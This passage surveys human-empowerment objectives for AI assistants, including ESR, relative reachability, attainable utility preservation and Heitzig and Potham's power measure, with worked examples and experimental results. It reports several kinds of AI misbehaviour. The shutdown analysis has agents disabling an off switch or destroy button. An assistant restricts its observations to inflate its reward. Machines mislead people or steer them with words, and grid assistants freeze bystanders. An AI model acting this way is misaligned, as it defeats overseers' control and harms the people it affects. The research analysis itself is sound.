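$$\phi(s,a^R,a^H)\cdot\psi(g) = \log\frac{p(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1\,p(g)}, \qquad \phi'(s,a^R)\cdot\psi(g) = \log\frac{p(g\mid s,a^R)}{C_2\,p(g)}.$$

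Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels p(g):

$$\big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)\cdot\psi(g) = \log\frac{p(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{p(g\mid s,a^R)} + \log\frac{C_2}{C_1}.$$

Up to a constant, the difference is a log ratio that measures how much more likely the person's action made the later state, given the assistant's action. The average of this log ratio is the influence of the person's action. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) later applied nearly the same ratio to agents built on language models.

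### A fork in the path

Suppose a person at a fork turns left half the time and right half the time. After turning left, she is later in the kitchen with probability 0.8 and in the garden with probability 0.2. After turning right, the two probabilities are reversed, so from the fork she reaches each place with probability 0.5. In the full record, which includes many other situations, the kitchen makes up 10% of later states and the garden 25%.

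If she turns left and is later in the kitchen, the inner product that includes her action is log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 in bits, ignoring constants. The one that leaves it out is log₂(0.5/0.1) = 2.32, so the difference is 0.68 bits. If she ends up in the garden instead, the inner products are log₂(0.2/0.25) = −0.32 and log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1, so the difference is −1.32 bits. Weighting the two differences by the probabilities of their outcomes gives 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits. The average for a right turn is the same, so her effective empowerment at the fork is 0.28 bits.

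Now suppose a block closes the right-hand path, so that she reaches the kitchen with probability 0.8 whichever way she turns. The probabilities with and without her action are equal, so every difference is zero. An assistant that moves the block can raise the average from zero to 0.28 bits. If it carried her to the kitchen instead, her turn would still not affect where she ends up, and the average would stay at zero.

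The calculation does not depend on which action leads where. If the assistant swapped the paths, so that turning left usually led to the garden, the average would still be 0.28 bits, although she might lose her way until she learned the change. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), crediting Reddy, Levine and Dragan, similarly notes that randomly reassigning the keys on a keyboard does not change how much information passes from the user's commands to the next state.

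### Training the assistant

ESR uses the difference between the inner products as the assistant's reward,

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)\cdot\psi(g),$$

where g is a later state that actually occurred. Any single reward depends on which later state happens to come up, as at the fork, but over many steps the rewards average out to the person's influence. Myers and colleagues also tried replacing the sampled state with a formula for the average, which assumes that the representations of later states follow a normal distribution. That version worked less well.

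Training begins with random representations and an assistant that acts at random, and then repeats three steps:

1. The assistant and the person act together for a while, and the program stores what happened in a memory called a replay buffer.
2. The program updates the three representations using the InfoNCE objective.
3. The program calculates rewards from the updated representations and uses them to improve the assistant's policy.

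For the third step, Myers and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to predict the reward that will follow. The assistant's reward changes as the representations improve, so the critic has to keep adjusting its predictions. The buffer also contains experience with earlier versions of the assistant, so the estimated probabilities can partly reflect those versions rather than the current one.

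The constant log(C₂/C₁) adds the same amount to the reward at every step, so, as Myers and colleagues point out, it does not change which policy is best. This holds as long as the assistant cannot affect how long an episode lasts. If it could, a positive constant would reward it for prolonging the episode.

Two further experiments on the block grid tested parts of this design. An assistant that took whichever action gave the most immediate reward did far worse than one that planned ahead. Leaving the assistant's own action out of the representations also hurt performance, especially with many blocks. Myers and colleagues suggest that including this action removes a source of uncertainty and makes true futures easier to recognise. Including it also means that the reward measures the person's influence given the assistant's action, although she may not know that action when she acts.

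### How far apart the futures lie

Myers and colleagues also describe effective empowerment geometrically. In a world with three states, a prediction of where the person will be consists of three probabilities that add up to one. This prediction is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each action open to her gives one such point. The farther apart these points are, the more her choice of action affects where she ends up. Choosing at random between actions gives the points in between, so her actions mark out a shape inside the triangle. An assistant that moves a block out of her way can spread the points and enlarge the shape.

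The distance in this picture is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution p differs from another distribution q:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

The centre is the average of all the points, weighted by how often she chooses each action. The mutual information is exactly the average divergence of the points from the centre, with the same weights. Myers and colleagues make the stronger claim that the mutual information equals the divergence of the point furthest from the centre. This holds when she chooses her actions in the proportions that achieve channel capacity, but not for an arbitrary policy.

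With the four-button panel, the average divergence can be much smaller than the largest. If she presses all four buttons equally often, every point lies 2 bits from the centre, so the average and largest divergences are equal. If she presses the kitchen button 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the kitchen's point lies 0.04 bits from the centre and the others lie 6.64 bits away. Her effective empowerment is the weighted average, 0.24 bits, which is less than a twentieth of the largest divergence.

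Myers and colleagues base this part of their analysis on *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which proves the equality only for the proportions that maximise mutual information. The paper explains that giving more weight to options far from the centre raises mutual information, so at the maximum every option in use must be equally far from the centre. Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ESR, likewise state the result for potential empowerment.

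The error affects what one can expect of the assistant, but not the training procedure, which never calculates the largest divergence. The size of the shape describes what the person could do, while ESR's reward depends on how often she does it. Suppose she leaves a building by the fire exit on one day in a thousand and by the front door otherwise. Her choice between them can carry at most 0.011 bits, so the reward gives the assistant almost no reason to keep the fire exit clear. Myers and colleagues consider the dependence on her behaviour an advantage, because the assistant helps her reach the states she seems to want instead of every possible state. That is reasonable for everyday options, but not for options like the fire exit, which are valuable because she might need them.

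### More blocks on the grid

Myers and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, effective empowerment is linked to a person's average reward. They also tested ESR in two simulated settings. One was the block grid from Du and colleagues, with the original two blocks and in harder versions with five, seven and ten. On a five-by-five grid, there are 300 ways to place two identical blocks and about 3.3 million ways to place ten.

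They compared ESR with AvE, with an assistant that acted at random, and with two methods that estimate what the person wants. The goal-inference method, from Du and colleagues, had access to a model of the world. The reward-inference method estimated a reward function from the person's behaviour.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually performed about equally well, though AvE learned faster. With five or more blocks, ESR earned clearly higher rewards than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on everything except the two-block task. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

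AvE did worse with more blocks, even though its variance proxy freed the simulated person in at least 99% of trials in the original experiments. Myers and colleagues think scale caused the failure. They did not test a helper that used exact empowerment, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether AvE estimated empowerment poorly or empowerment is a poor objective.

### Helping a simulated cook

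The other setting was Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two players prepare dishes in a small kitchen. Here the networks received images. The "person" was a program that earlier researchers had trained to imitate demonstrations of play, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around. The team score was as follows, with the margins of error that the paper reports:

| Kitchen | Random helper | AvE | Reward inference | ESR |
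|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 69.26 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 91.33 ± 4.08 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 59.36 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 72.00 ± 5.37 |
| Coordination Ring | 6.02 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 8.40 ± 0.69 |

ESR did best in every kitchen, but the other trained helpers were weak baselines. AvE scored below the random helper in all three kitchens, and reward inference did so in two. In Coordination Ring, both were within their margins of error of the random helper's score. In Cramped Room, the simulated cook scored far lower with either of them than with the random helper.

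The random helper is therefore the more informative comparison. ESR scored 32% higher than the random helper in Cramped Room, 21% higher in Asymmetric Advantages and 40% higher in Coordination Ring. These gains are much smaller than ESR's eighteenfold lead over AvE in Cramped Room. The Coordination Ring result averages only five training runs, compared with fifteen for Cramped Room. The comparison also lacks a helper trained directly on the game's score, which would have shown how much of the possible benefit ESR achieved.

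Myers and colleagues describe one behaviour that fits the aim of the method. In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited until the cook had put an onion into an empty pot, then added another onion to the same pot, although it could have finished filling a second pot that was nearly full. Adding to the same pot made the cook's choice of pot matter more. This one example doesn't show whether it also produced soup sooner.

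### What the method requires

Although ESR needs no model of what the person wants, it must observe her actions. This is easy in a game, where each action is a key press. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that it could be difficult elsewhere and leave inferring her actions to later work.

They also call ESR an on-policy method, by which they mean that the assistant has to learn by trial and error. Garg and colleagues place it among methods that learn from off-policy samples, meaning data collected under other policies, and the replay buffer does contain such data. Under either label, the assistant needs a lot of new experience with the person. Training on the grid took roughly 250,000 steps with two blocks and 1.5 million with ten. At one step per second, that would be about 69 and 417 hours, and the person would be working with a clumsy assistant for much of that time. All the people in these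 experiments were simulated, and Myers and colleagues note that real people may behave differently.

The method also assumes a single person to assist. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies settings with a bystander and measures harm to them as a fall in the influence of their actions. Myers and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of the reward would train an assistant to disempower someone. Even with the right sign, the reward can conflict with goals that close off other options, such as having a child.

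ESR also assumes that the person and the assistant share one state space, with no separate account of what each can observe. This matters when the assistant knows something she does not. In the earlier example, a coin toss decides the wiring of two buttons each morning. If the assistant can see the wiring but the person cannot, she presses at random. Given the wiring, her press determines which room opens, so ESR's formula gives 1 bit, even though she cannot choose the room. If the assistant then tells her the wiring, she always presses the button for the kitchen, because she wants the kitchen every day. Her press is now fully predictable from the wiring, so the formula gives zero. The assistant loses its reward by helping her, because mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about her action given the observed state.

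Myers and colleagues also caution that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the reward. For example, suppose the person always enters whichever of two rooms is lit, and each is lit half the time. An assistant that sees the lights can predict her choice, so it measures zero bits of influence. If it stops observing the lights, her choice appears random and still determines where she ends up, so the measured influence rises to 1 bit even though nothing has changed for her.

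## Rewards for keeping a person's goals attainable

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect the future, but not whether she might want any of the possible futures. Another reason to keep choices open, from economics, is that a person who chooses later may know better what she wants. Several proposed objectives for AI systems follow this reasoning more closely than empowerment does, because they value options by the goals those options serve.

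### The value of choosing later

In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a piece of wild land when the development would be irreversible and people may know more in a few years about the value of leaving the land untouched. They showed that this is a reason to hold back, even for a planner who cares only about average results. They called the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which many writers now shorten to option value.

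Suppose a person is considering two courses of action. Each will turn out to be worth 1 or 0 to her, with equal chance and independently of the other. If she must choose now, she can expect 0.5 whichever she picks. If she can wait until she knows what each is worth, she gets 1 unless both turn out worthless, which happens a quarter of the time, so she can expect 0.75. If the two courses are identical, the second adds nothing and she can expect 0.5 even if she waits. If one is good exactly when the other is bad, she can always get 1 by waiting.

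A count of reachable states doesn't distinguish these cases. As long as the two courses lead to different states, she has two options and 1 bit of empowerment, although the pair may be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. Counting also exaggerates the value of adding options to a long list. Ten independent courses are worth 0.999 together, so another ten add almost nothing, but doubling the number of reachable states always adds a full bit of empowerment.

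In 1979 David Kreps gave this preference for flexibility a general form. His subject was a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. He proved that if her preferences between menus meet a few conditions, she chooses as though she were unsure of her own future tastes. The value of a menu M is then

$$V(M) = \sum_k p_k \max_{x\in M} u_k(x),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that she will have taste k, and $u_k(x)$ is what item x would be worth to her if she did. Her choices between menus do not reveal the probabilities, because a taste that is twice as likely has the same effect on V as one that is twice as strong. Anyone who wants to use the formula must therefore get the weights from somewhere else.

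### Penalising a machine for closing off options

AI safety researchers first applied similar reasoning to a machine's own options. A robot that earns a reward for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way if its reward does not depend on vases, and designers cannot list every such side effect in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore penalised the loss of reachable states in general. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

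$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90.

The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

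$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states of the world, ignoring any gains. The designer multiplies it by a constant and subtracts it from the task reward. A robot told to make an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues rejected it because the agent would receive the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vases, but each additional vase adds less to it. If we ignore delays and everything else in a room except whether each vase is intact or broken, the penalty is the fraction of arrangements that the agent can no longer reach. Breaking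 one vase rules out half of them, breaking two rules out three quarters, and breaking ten rules out 99.9%, with the tenth vase adding less than 0.1 percentage points.

Empowerment depends only on how many states the agent can reach, while relative reachability also depends on which ones. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent destroys a sushi dish on a conveyor belt and puts a vase there instead. Its empowerment could stay the same, because it gains as many options as it loses. Relative reachability does not offset the loss with the gain, so the agent is still penalized for destroying the sushi.

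Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reaching states to earning any kind of reward. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions as a sample of what someone might later ask the agent to do. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of kind i that the agent could expect in total if it took action a now, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

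$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

Scale(s) is usually the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, which makes the result independent of the units of reward. The designer chooses λ, and a larger value makes the agent more cautious. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary rewards with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during use to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

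The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues gave every state in a small grid world a random number between 0 and 1 and used those numbers as a reward function. Five such functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The researchers tested for five side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. A version of the agent that planned ahead avoided all five, while an ordinary agent avoided only two. Their explanation is that abilities tend to go together, so broken factory equipment, for example, gets in the way of many goals at once. In a grid world with a handful of objects, almost any goal involves the crate. It is less clear that random goals would protect what people care about in a furnished house.

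The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the belt to keep a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks will collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Turner and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step.

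### From the machine's options to the person's

Both penalties concern what the machine can do, as Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham point out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and its 2026 revision, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. A robot that pushes a wardrobe in front of a door loses almost nothing if it can push it back, but a person who cannot move the wardrobe loses access to the room.

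Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses, so if its formula measured the person's abilities instead of the machine's, a robot would be penalised for unlocking a door for her. Penalising gains makes sense for the machine's own abilities, because an agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that lets itself be shut down. In Turner and colleagues' tests, a version that penalised only losses did disable the switch. An assistant has to be free to increase the person's abilities, but if she can do more with its help than without it, the assistant may have a reason to resist being switched off.

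Another difficulty is that the maximum in both formulas assumes the agent will find the best way to reach each state or earn each reward. A person may not know that a door is unlocked, or may take the wrong corridor, so an objective based on her abilities needs a model of how she acts.

### Goal attainment and individual power

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states that would satisfy it. Goal attainment is the probability that the person would reach the goal if she pursued it, discounted for delay. For a goal g and state s,

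$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g,\\ 0 & \text{if the process has ended outside } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average in the last line covers the possible next states s′, given how the machine and other people behave and how she would act to pursue g. The machine can calculate her attainment by working backwards from the goal. If γ is 0.9 and she is one step from a goal that she reaches 80% of the time, her attainment is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One step earlier it is 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65.

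Individual power combines her attainment over all the goals on a list into one number, in bits:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

A person who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of individual power. Ignoring delay, someone with the working four-button panel therefore has 2 bits of individual power, the same as their empowerment. The two-way switch opens the wrong room 10% of the time, so each room has an attainment of 0.9. The user's individual power is then 0.85 bits if the exponent ζ is 1 and 0.70 bits if it is 2, compared with 0.53 bits of empowerment. For a single choice by a perfectly rational person, individual power is never less than empowerment when ζ is 1.

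Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms that they think any measure of a person's power should satisfy. The measure should treat all goals alike and rise when any goal becomes more attainable. A goal that she cannot reach should add nothing. Goals that two situations affect equally should not change how the situations compare. Together, these axioms require a sum over goals. Slowing everything down equally should also not change which of two situations gives her more power, and this leads to the exponent. Power over two unrelated parts of life should add up, which requires the logarithm. For example, if she can choose freely among four rooms and two meals, she has 2 + 1 = 3 bits of power.

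The axioms allow a person to have high individual power without any control, because goals can overlap. Suppose her listed goals are a tidy house, a cooked dinner, a repaired bicycle and a watered garden. If a machine did all four whatever she did, each goal would have an attainment of 1 and her individual power would be 2 bits, the same as if she could choose freely among four rooms. Her empowerment would be zero. The 2025 version favours a list in which every course of events fulfils exactly one goal, and such a list rules out this result. The 2026 version only requires that every state belong to some goal, so a designer who wants the measure to reflect control must choose the list carefully.

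### Breadth against reliability

The exponent ζ sets how much a few reliable goals count compared with many unreliable ones. For example, the machine might have to choose between arranging for a person to have three goals that she would each attain with probability 0.9 and ten that she would each attain with probability 0.3.

| Situation | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
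| Three goals at 0.9 | 1.43 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Ten goals at 0.3 | 1.58 bits | −0.15 bits |

At ζ = 1 the machine would choose the ten unreliable goals, because 10 × 0.3 is more than 3 × 0.9. At ζ = 2 it would choose the three reliable ones, because squaring reduces 0.3 to 0.09 but 0.9 only to 0.81. The ranking changes at about ζ = 1.1.

Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1 because one of their axioms states that power should rise when attainment shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. In their example, a person has more power if she can choose between two certain outcomes than if she can choose between two coin tosses. They suggest ζ = 2 because it makes full control and no control symmetric. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If chance picks among the outcomes with equal probability and she has no influence, her power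 is −log₂ k bits, which is the same size with the opposite sign.

The elegance of that symmetry isn't evidence about what people prefer, and a ζ above 1 can conflict with option value. Suppose the person will want one of the ten goals, with equal probability, and will find out which before she acts. If all ten have an attainment of 0.3, she gets what she wants 30% of the time. If three have an attainment of 0.9 and she cannot reach the others, she gets what she wants 27% of the time. Kreps's formula, with each goal worth 1 to a person who wants it, ranks the ten unreliable goals higher, as does ζ = 1. A machine with ζ = 2 would give her the three reliable goals, even though she would be slightly less likely to get what she wanted. She might still prefer the reliable goals if she needs to make plans that depend on success, but the calculation doesn't include those plans.

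### Allowing for mistakes

Because attainment depends on how the person would actually act, the machine can take her limitations into account. In the 2025 version, the machine assumes that she sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise follows Boltzmann rationality, choosing each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where Q is how well the action serves her goal. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best action when β is very large.

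The machine would therefore not offer her too many options. If she faces k options that each satisfy a different goal, she picks the right one with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+k-1)$, which falls as k grows. Her individual power is highest when k is about $(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, she does best with about six options, which give her 1.09 bits of power. Twenty options would give her only 0.65 bits, although her empowerment would rise to 4.32 bits.

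This makes the objective more realistic than empowerment, but it also gives the machine a reason to withhold options from people it considers incompetent. A person whose β is 3 does best with about 19 options, but a machine that estimates her β at 1 would offer her two. The formula does not penalise this mistake, because the machine judges the result with the same wrong estimate.

Heitzig and Potham also show why the machine would ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, each exchange takes one step, and γ is 0.99. If the machine obeys at once, her attainment is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again when her answers disagree, her attainment rises to 0.96. If it asks her to confirm twice, her attainment is slightly below 0.96 because of the extra delay.

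In the 2025 version, the machine also assumes that she expects it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. This assumption rewards the machine for making commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly or promising to respond to a command in a certain way. Once the machine has ruled out the bad responses, she can safely pursue goals that depend on its cooperation. Heitzig and Potham include the assumption for this reason, and do not present it as a realistic account of people.

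### Adding up several people

A machine that affects many people needs a rule for comparing gains to one with losses to another. The 2026 version combines their individual powers $I_h$ into

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where ξ is greater than zero and sets how strongly the measure favours people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1. If one person has 3 bits and another has 1, P is 0.68. If each has 2 bits, P rises to 1, although the total is unchanged. This follows from an axiom that economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle: moving power from a person with more to a person with less, without reversing their positions, is an improvement.

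The formula gives especially strong protection to a person's last bit of power. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, the machine cannot justify taking one person's bit, no matter how much power it gives the other. With ξ = 2, it cannot justify taking that bit even by giving unlimited power to three others who had 1 bit each. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

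The formula behaves strangely when the number of people changes. If ξ is 1, one person with 2 bits gives P = 2, but two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, because each additional person adds to the sum, which lowers P. To prevent a death from raising P, Heitzig and Potham keep the set of people fixed, so a person who dies still counts, with little or no power. Heitzig and Potham expect problems like those of population ethics if the approach is applied on a very large scale.

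The last step combines P over time and over uncertain futures into long-term power, L. For each possible future, the machine calculates a score Z that rises as people's power falls, and then averages over the futures:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_r^k \, 2^{-\eta P_k}, \qquad L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\,[Z^\rho].$$

Here $P_k$ is the value of P after k more steps, $\gamma_r$ sets how much the future counts, and η and ρ set how strongly the machine prefers power that is even over time and certain. If only one moment matters and η and ρ are both 1, an even chance of P = 3 or P = 1 is worth 1.68 bits, less than the 2 bits for a certain P = 2. The axioms for time and uncertainty also allow a plain average, or a preference for inequality and risk. Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious form because they want the machine to prefer evenness and certainty. The machine then favours actions that lead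 to a higher L, but it does not always take the highest-valued one, since the measure may omit something important.

### What such a machine would do

Heitzig and Potham expect that, with the right parameters, this machine will divide resources fairly, follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and hesitate to give someone the means to harm others. They base these predictions on informal reasoning. They have proofs about menu sizes, confirmations and commitments, but only for very small models.

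Their analysis of shutdown is less reassuring. They consider a machine that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In a numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the machine's help and 90 without it. The machine leaves the pause button working if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven, and it disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to use it. Because the pause button works only when the machine expects few presses, it is a weak safeguard, particularly if the machine overestimates the value of its help.

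Heitzig and Potham also expect that the machine might mislead people about one another. False beliefs could raise everyone's attainment if people would cooperate only when they wrongly believed that others would too. They suggest penalizing the machine for differences between what people believe about others and what it predicts. This penalty would matter in conversation, where an assistant acts mostly by changing people's beliefs.

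### Helping one person at another's expense

Most assistants serve one user, so their rewards do not include anyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues tested how this affects a bystander. In their simulations, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and bystander each take the shortest route to a goal and then receive a new goal. The assistant learns either to increase the user's effective empowerment or, in a separate version, to infer the user's goal and help with it.

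Yang and colleagues define disempowerment by comparison with a reference assistant:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later moments counting slightly less. $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is one that acts at random. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability and counted how many showed disempowerment:

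| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained by goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants. Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal or narrowed the passage to it. The goal-inference assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because it calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moved at random.

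The exact percentages depend on several design choices. The program deliberately put boxes around the user at the start, so the layouts were not a neutral sample. The published algorithm also measures something narrower than the definition. It fixes a person's first move, has everyone including the assistant act at random for the remaining two steps, and records where the person ends up. The trained assistant affects the score through the situations it creates, but the calculation leaves out how it would respond to the bystander's next move.

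The choice of baseline also determines whether an assistant is expected to help a bystander or only to avoid interfering. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, as in the penalty from Turner and colleagues.

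Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which each person had to collect a key before reaching a goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. An equal-weighted sum still allows the assistant to take control from one person if the other gains more, which the formula for P would often rule out. To compute the sum, the assistant must also know what every bystander can do.

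### Who chooses the goals

All these objectives avoid guessing a person's current goal, but someone still has to decide which goals count and how much. In attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies the auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, although Krakovna and colleagues note that people value some states much more than others and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Empowerment has no list of goals, but someone must decide which states to treat as different.

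Even with equal weights, a person's individual power depends on how finely the list divides goals. Suppose a machine can either repair a person's stove or unlock her front door, and the list contains "eat a hot meal" and "go outside". The two actions then add equally to her individual power. If someone replaces "eat a hot meal" with seven different dishes, but nothing about her or the house changes, repairing the stove gives her log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. Unlocking the door still gives her none, because a single certain goal is worth log₂ 1 = 0.

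Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and the opportunity it creates for manipulation. They hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals, without using data on any individual. Alternatively, they propose making every state a goal. That removes the need for a list but brings back the difficulty with counting states, because whoever divides the world into states then sets the weights.

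A further possibility, left to future work, is to start with equal weights and adjust them as the machine learns what the person wants. The sum over goals would become an average weighted by the machine's current beliefs about those goals. This would bring the measure closer to option value, which depends on how likely each taste is. The machine's help would also depend more on inferring her goals correctly, which the robot with the four doors failed to do.

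## Whether more empowerment means more goals reached

An assistant that increases a person's empowerment without knowing her goal is useful only if empowerment tends to make goals easier to reach. Salge and colleagues conjectured that it does. Their "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", as quoted by Ji and colleagues in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, holds that empowerment can motivate an artificial agent without reference to any task and still lead to behaviour that helps with many goals. The hypothesis does not specify which goals benefit or by how much. It also concerns an agent's own empowerment, so applying it to an assistant that empowers someone else requires a further argument.

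### Cannell's argument and the replies to it

Jacob Cannell's 2022 forum essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, starts from instrumental convergence. People's values differ and may change over a long life, but Cannell argues that almost everyone would benefit from more power, wealth, health and knowledge. He concludes that a safe AI does not have to learn a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us".

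Cannell also argues that an AI that empowers people would need little that other advanced AIs don't. In his view, any capable AI will need models of itself and of other people, and some way to estimate empowerment when it plans. Designers would make it altruistic by having it estimate other people's empowerment instead of its own. He therefore thinks that nearly every technical objection to an AI that empowers people also applies to one that empowers itself. This is a fair reply to doubts about whether a machine could calculate empowerment well enough, but it does not address the concern that people may want things that empowerment leaves out.

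Cannell accepts a serious drawback, which is that an altruistic AI would also begin by seeking power for itself, and people could not tell it from a selfish one by what it said or did. To tell them apart, he would rely on tests in simulated worlds and tools for examining a model's internals. He also notes that channel capacity overstates what people can do. Some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation counts that money as within reach, although nobody could work out the sequence.

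In a long reply to the essay, one commenter disputes that maximising people's empowerment would be good for them. The commenter agrees with another, Charlie Steiner, that an AI with this goal would aim to have people accumulate resources and never spend them. The AI could spend Monday gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing her into being more power-hungry, so that she gathers more resources herself for the rest of her life. The commenter does not see how the formula would favour the first option. People also want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, so an AI that treats these only as means to power would have different goals for people than they have for themselves.

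Cannell accepts that a long-term view favours saving over spending. A designer could make the AI discount the future as much as people do, so that it would give up some later wealth for enjoyment now. But too much discounting would undo the convergence his argument relies on, so he suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He also expects that an AI more capable than people could create wealth for them more effectively than it could brainwash them into being better earners.

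Learning human values for the short term requires the inference that empowerment was meant to avoid. The answer about brainwashing depends on the AI having a more efficient option, which a conversational assistant may not have because it acts mainly through words. In the essay, Cannell expects an AI to find it easy to use "some clever words" to steer people towards greater future empowerment, and he thinks the changes to their minds would probably be in their long-term interest.

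Instrumental convergence is also a claim about power in the ordinary sense, such as money and health. Empowerment is measured in bits, and three papers have examined mathematically whether more empowerment means more reward or more goals reached.

### A lower bound on reward

Myers and colleagues believe that their 2024 paper contains the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. Their theorem states that, under certain assumptions,

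$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time and measured with natural logarithms. $\mathcal{J}$ is her total reward, averaged over the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably she chooses the better action. The inequality is equivalent to $\mathcal{J} \ge (e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, so a given amount of empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward.

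The theorem assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, with Q now standing for the total reward she can expect after taking an action. She sometimes chooses the wrong action, but she knows the correct values of Q. Since those values depend on how the assistant will behave, the theorem also assumes that she understands the assistant well enough to predict its behavior.

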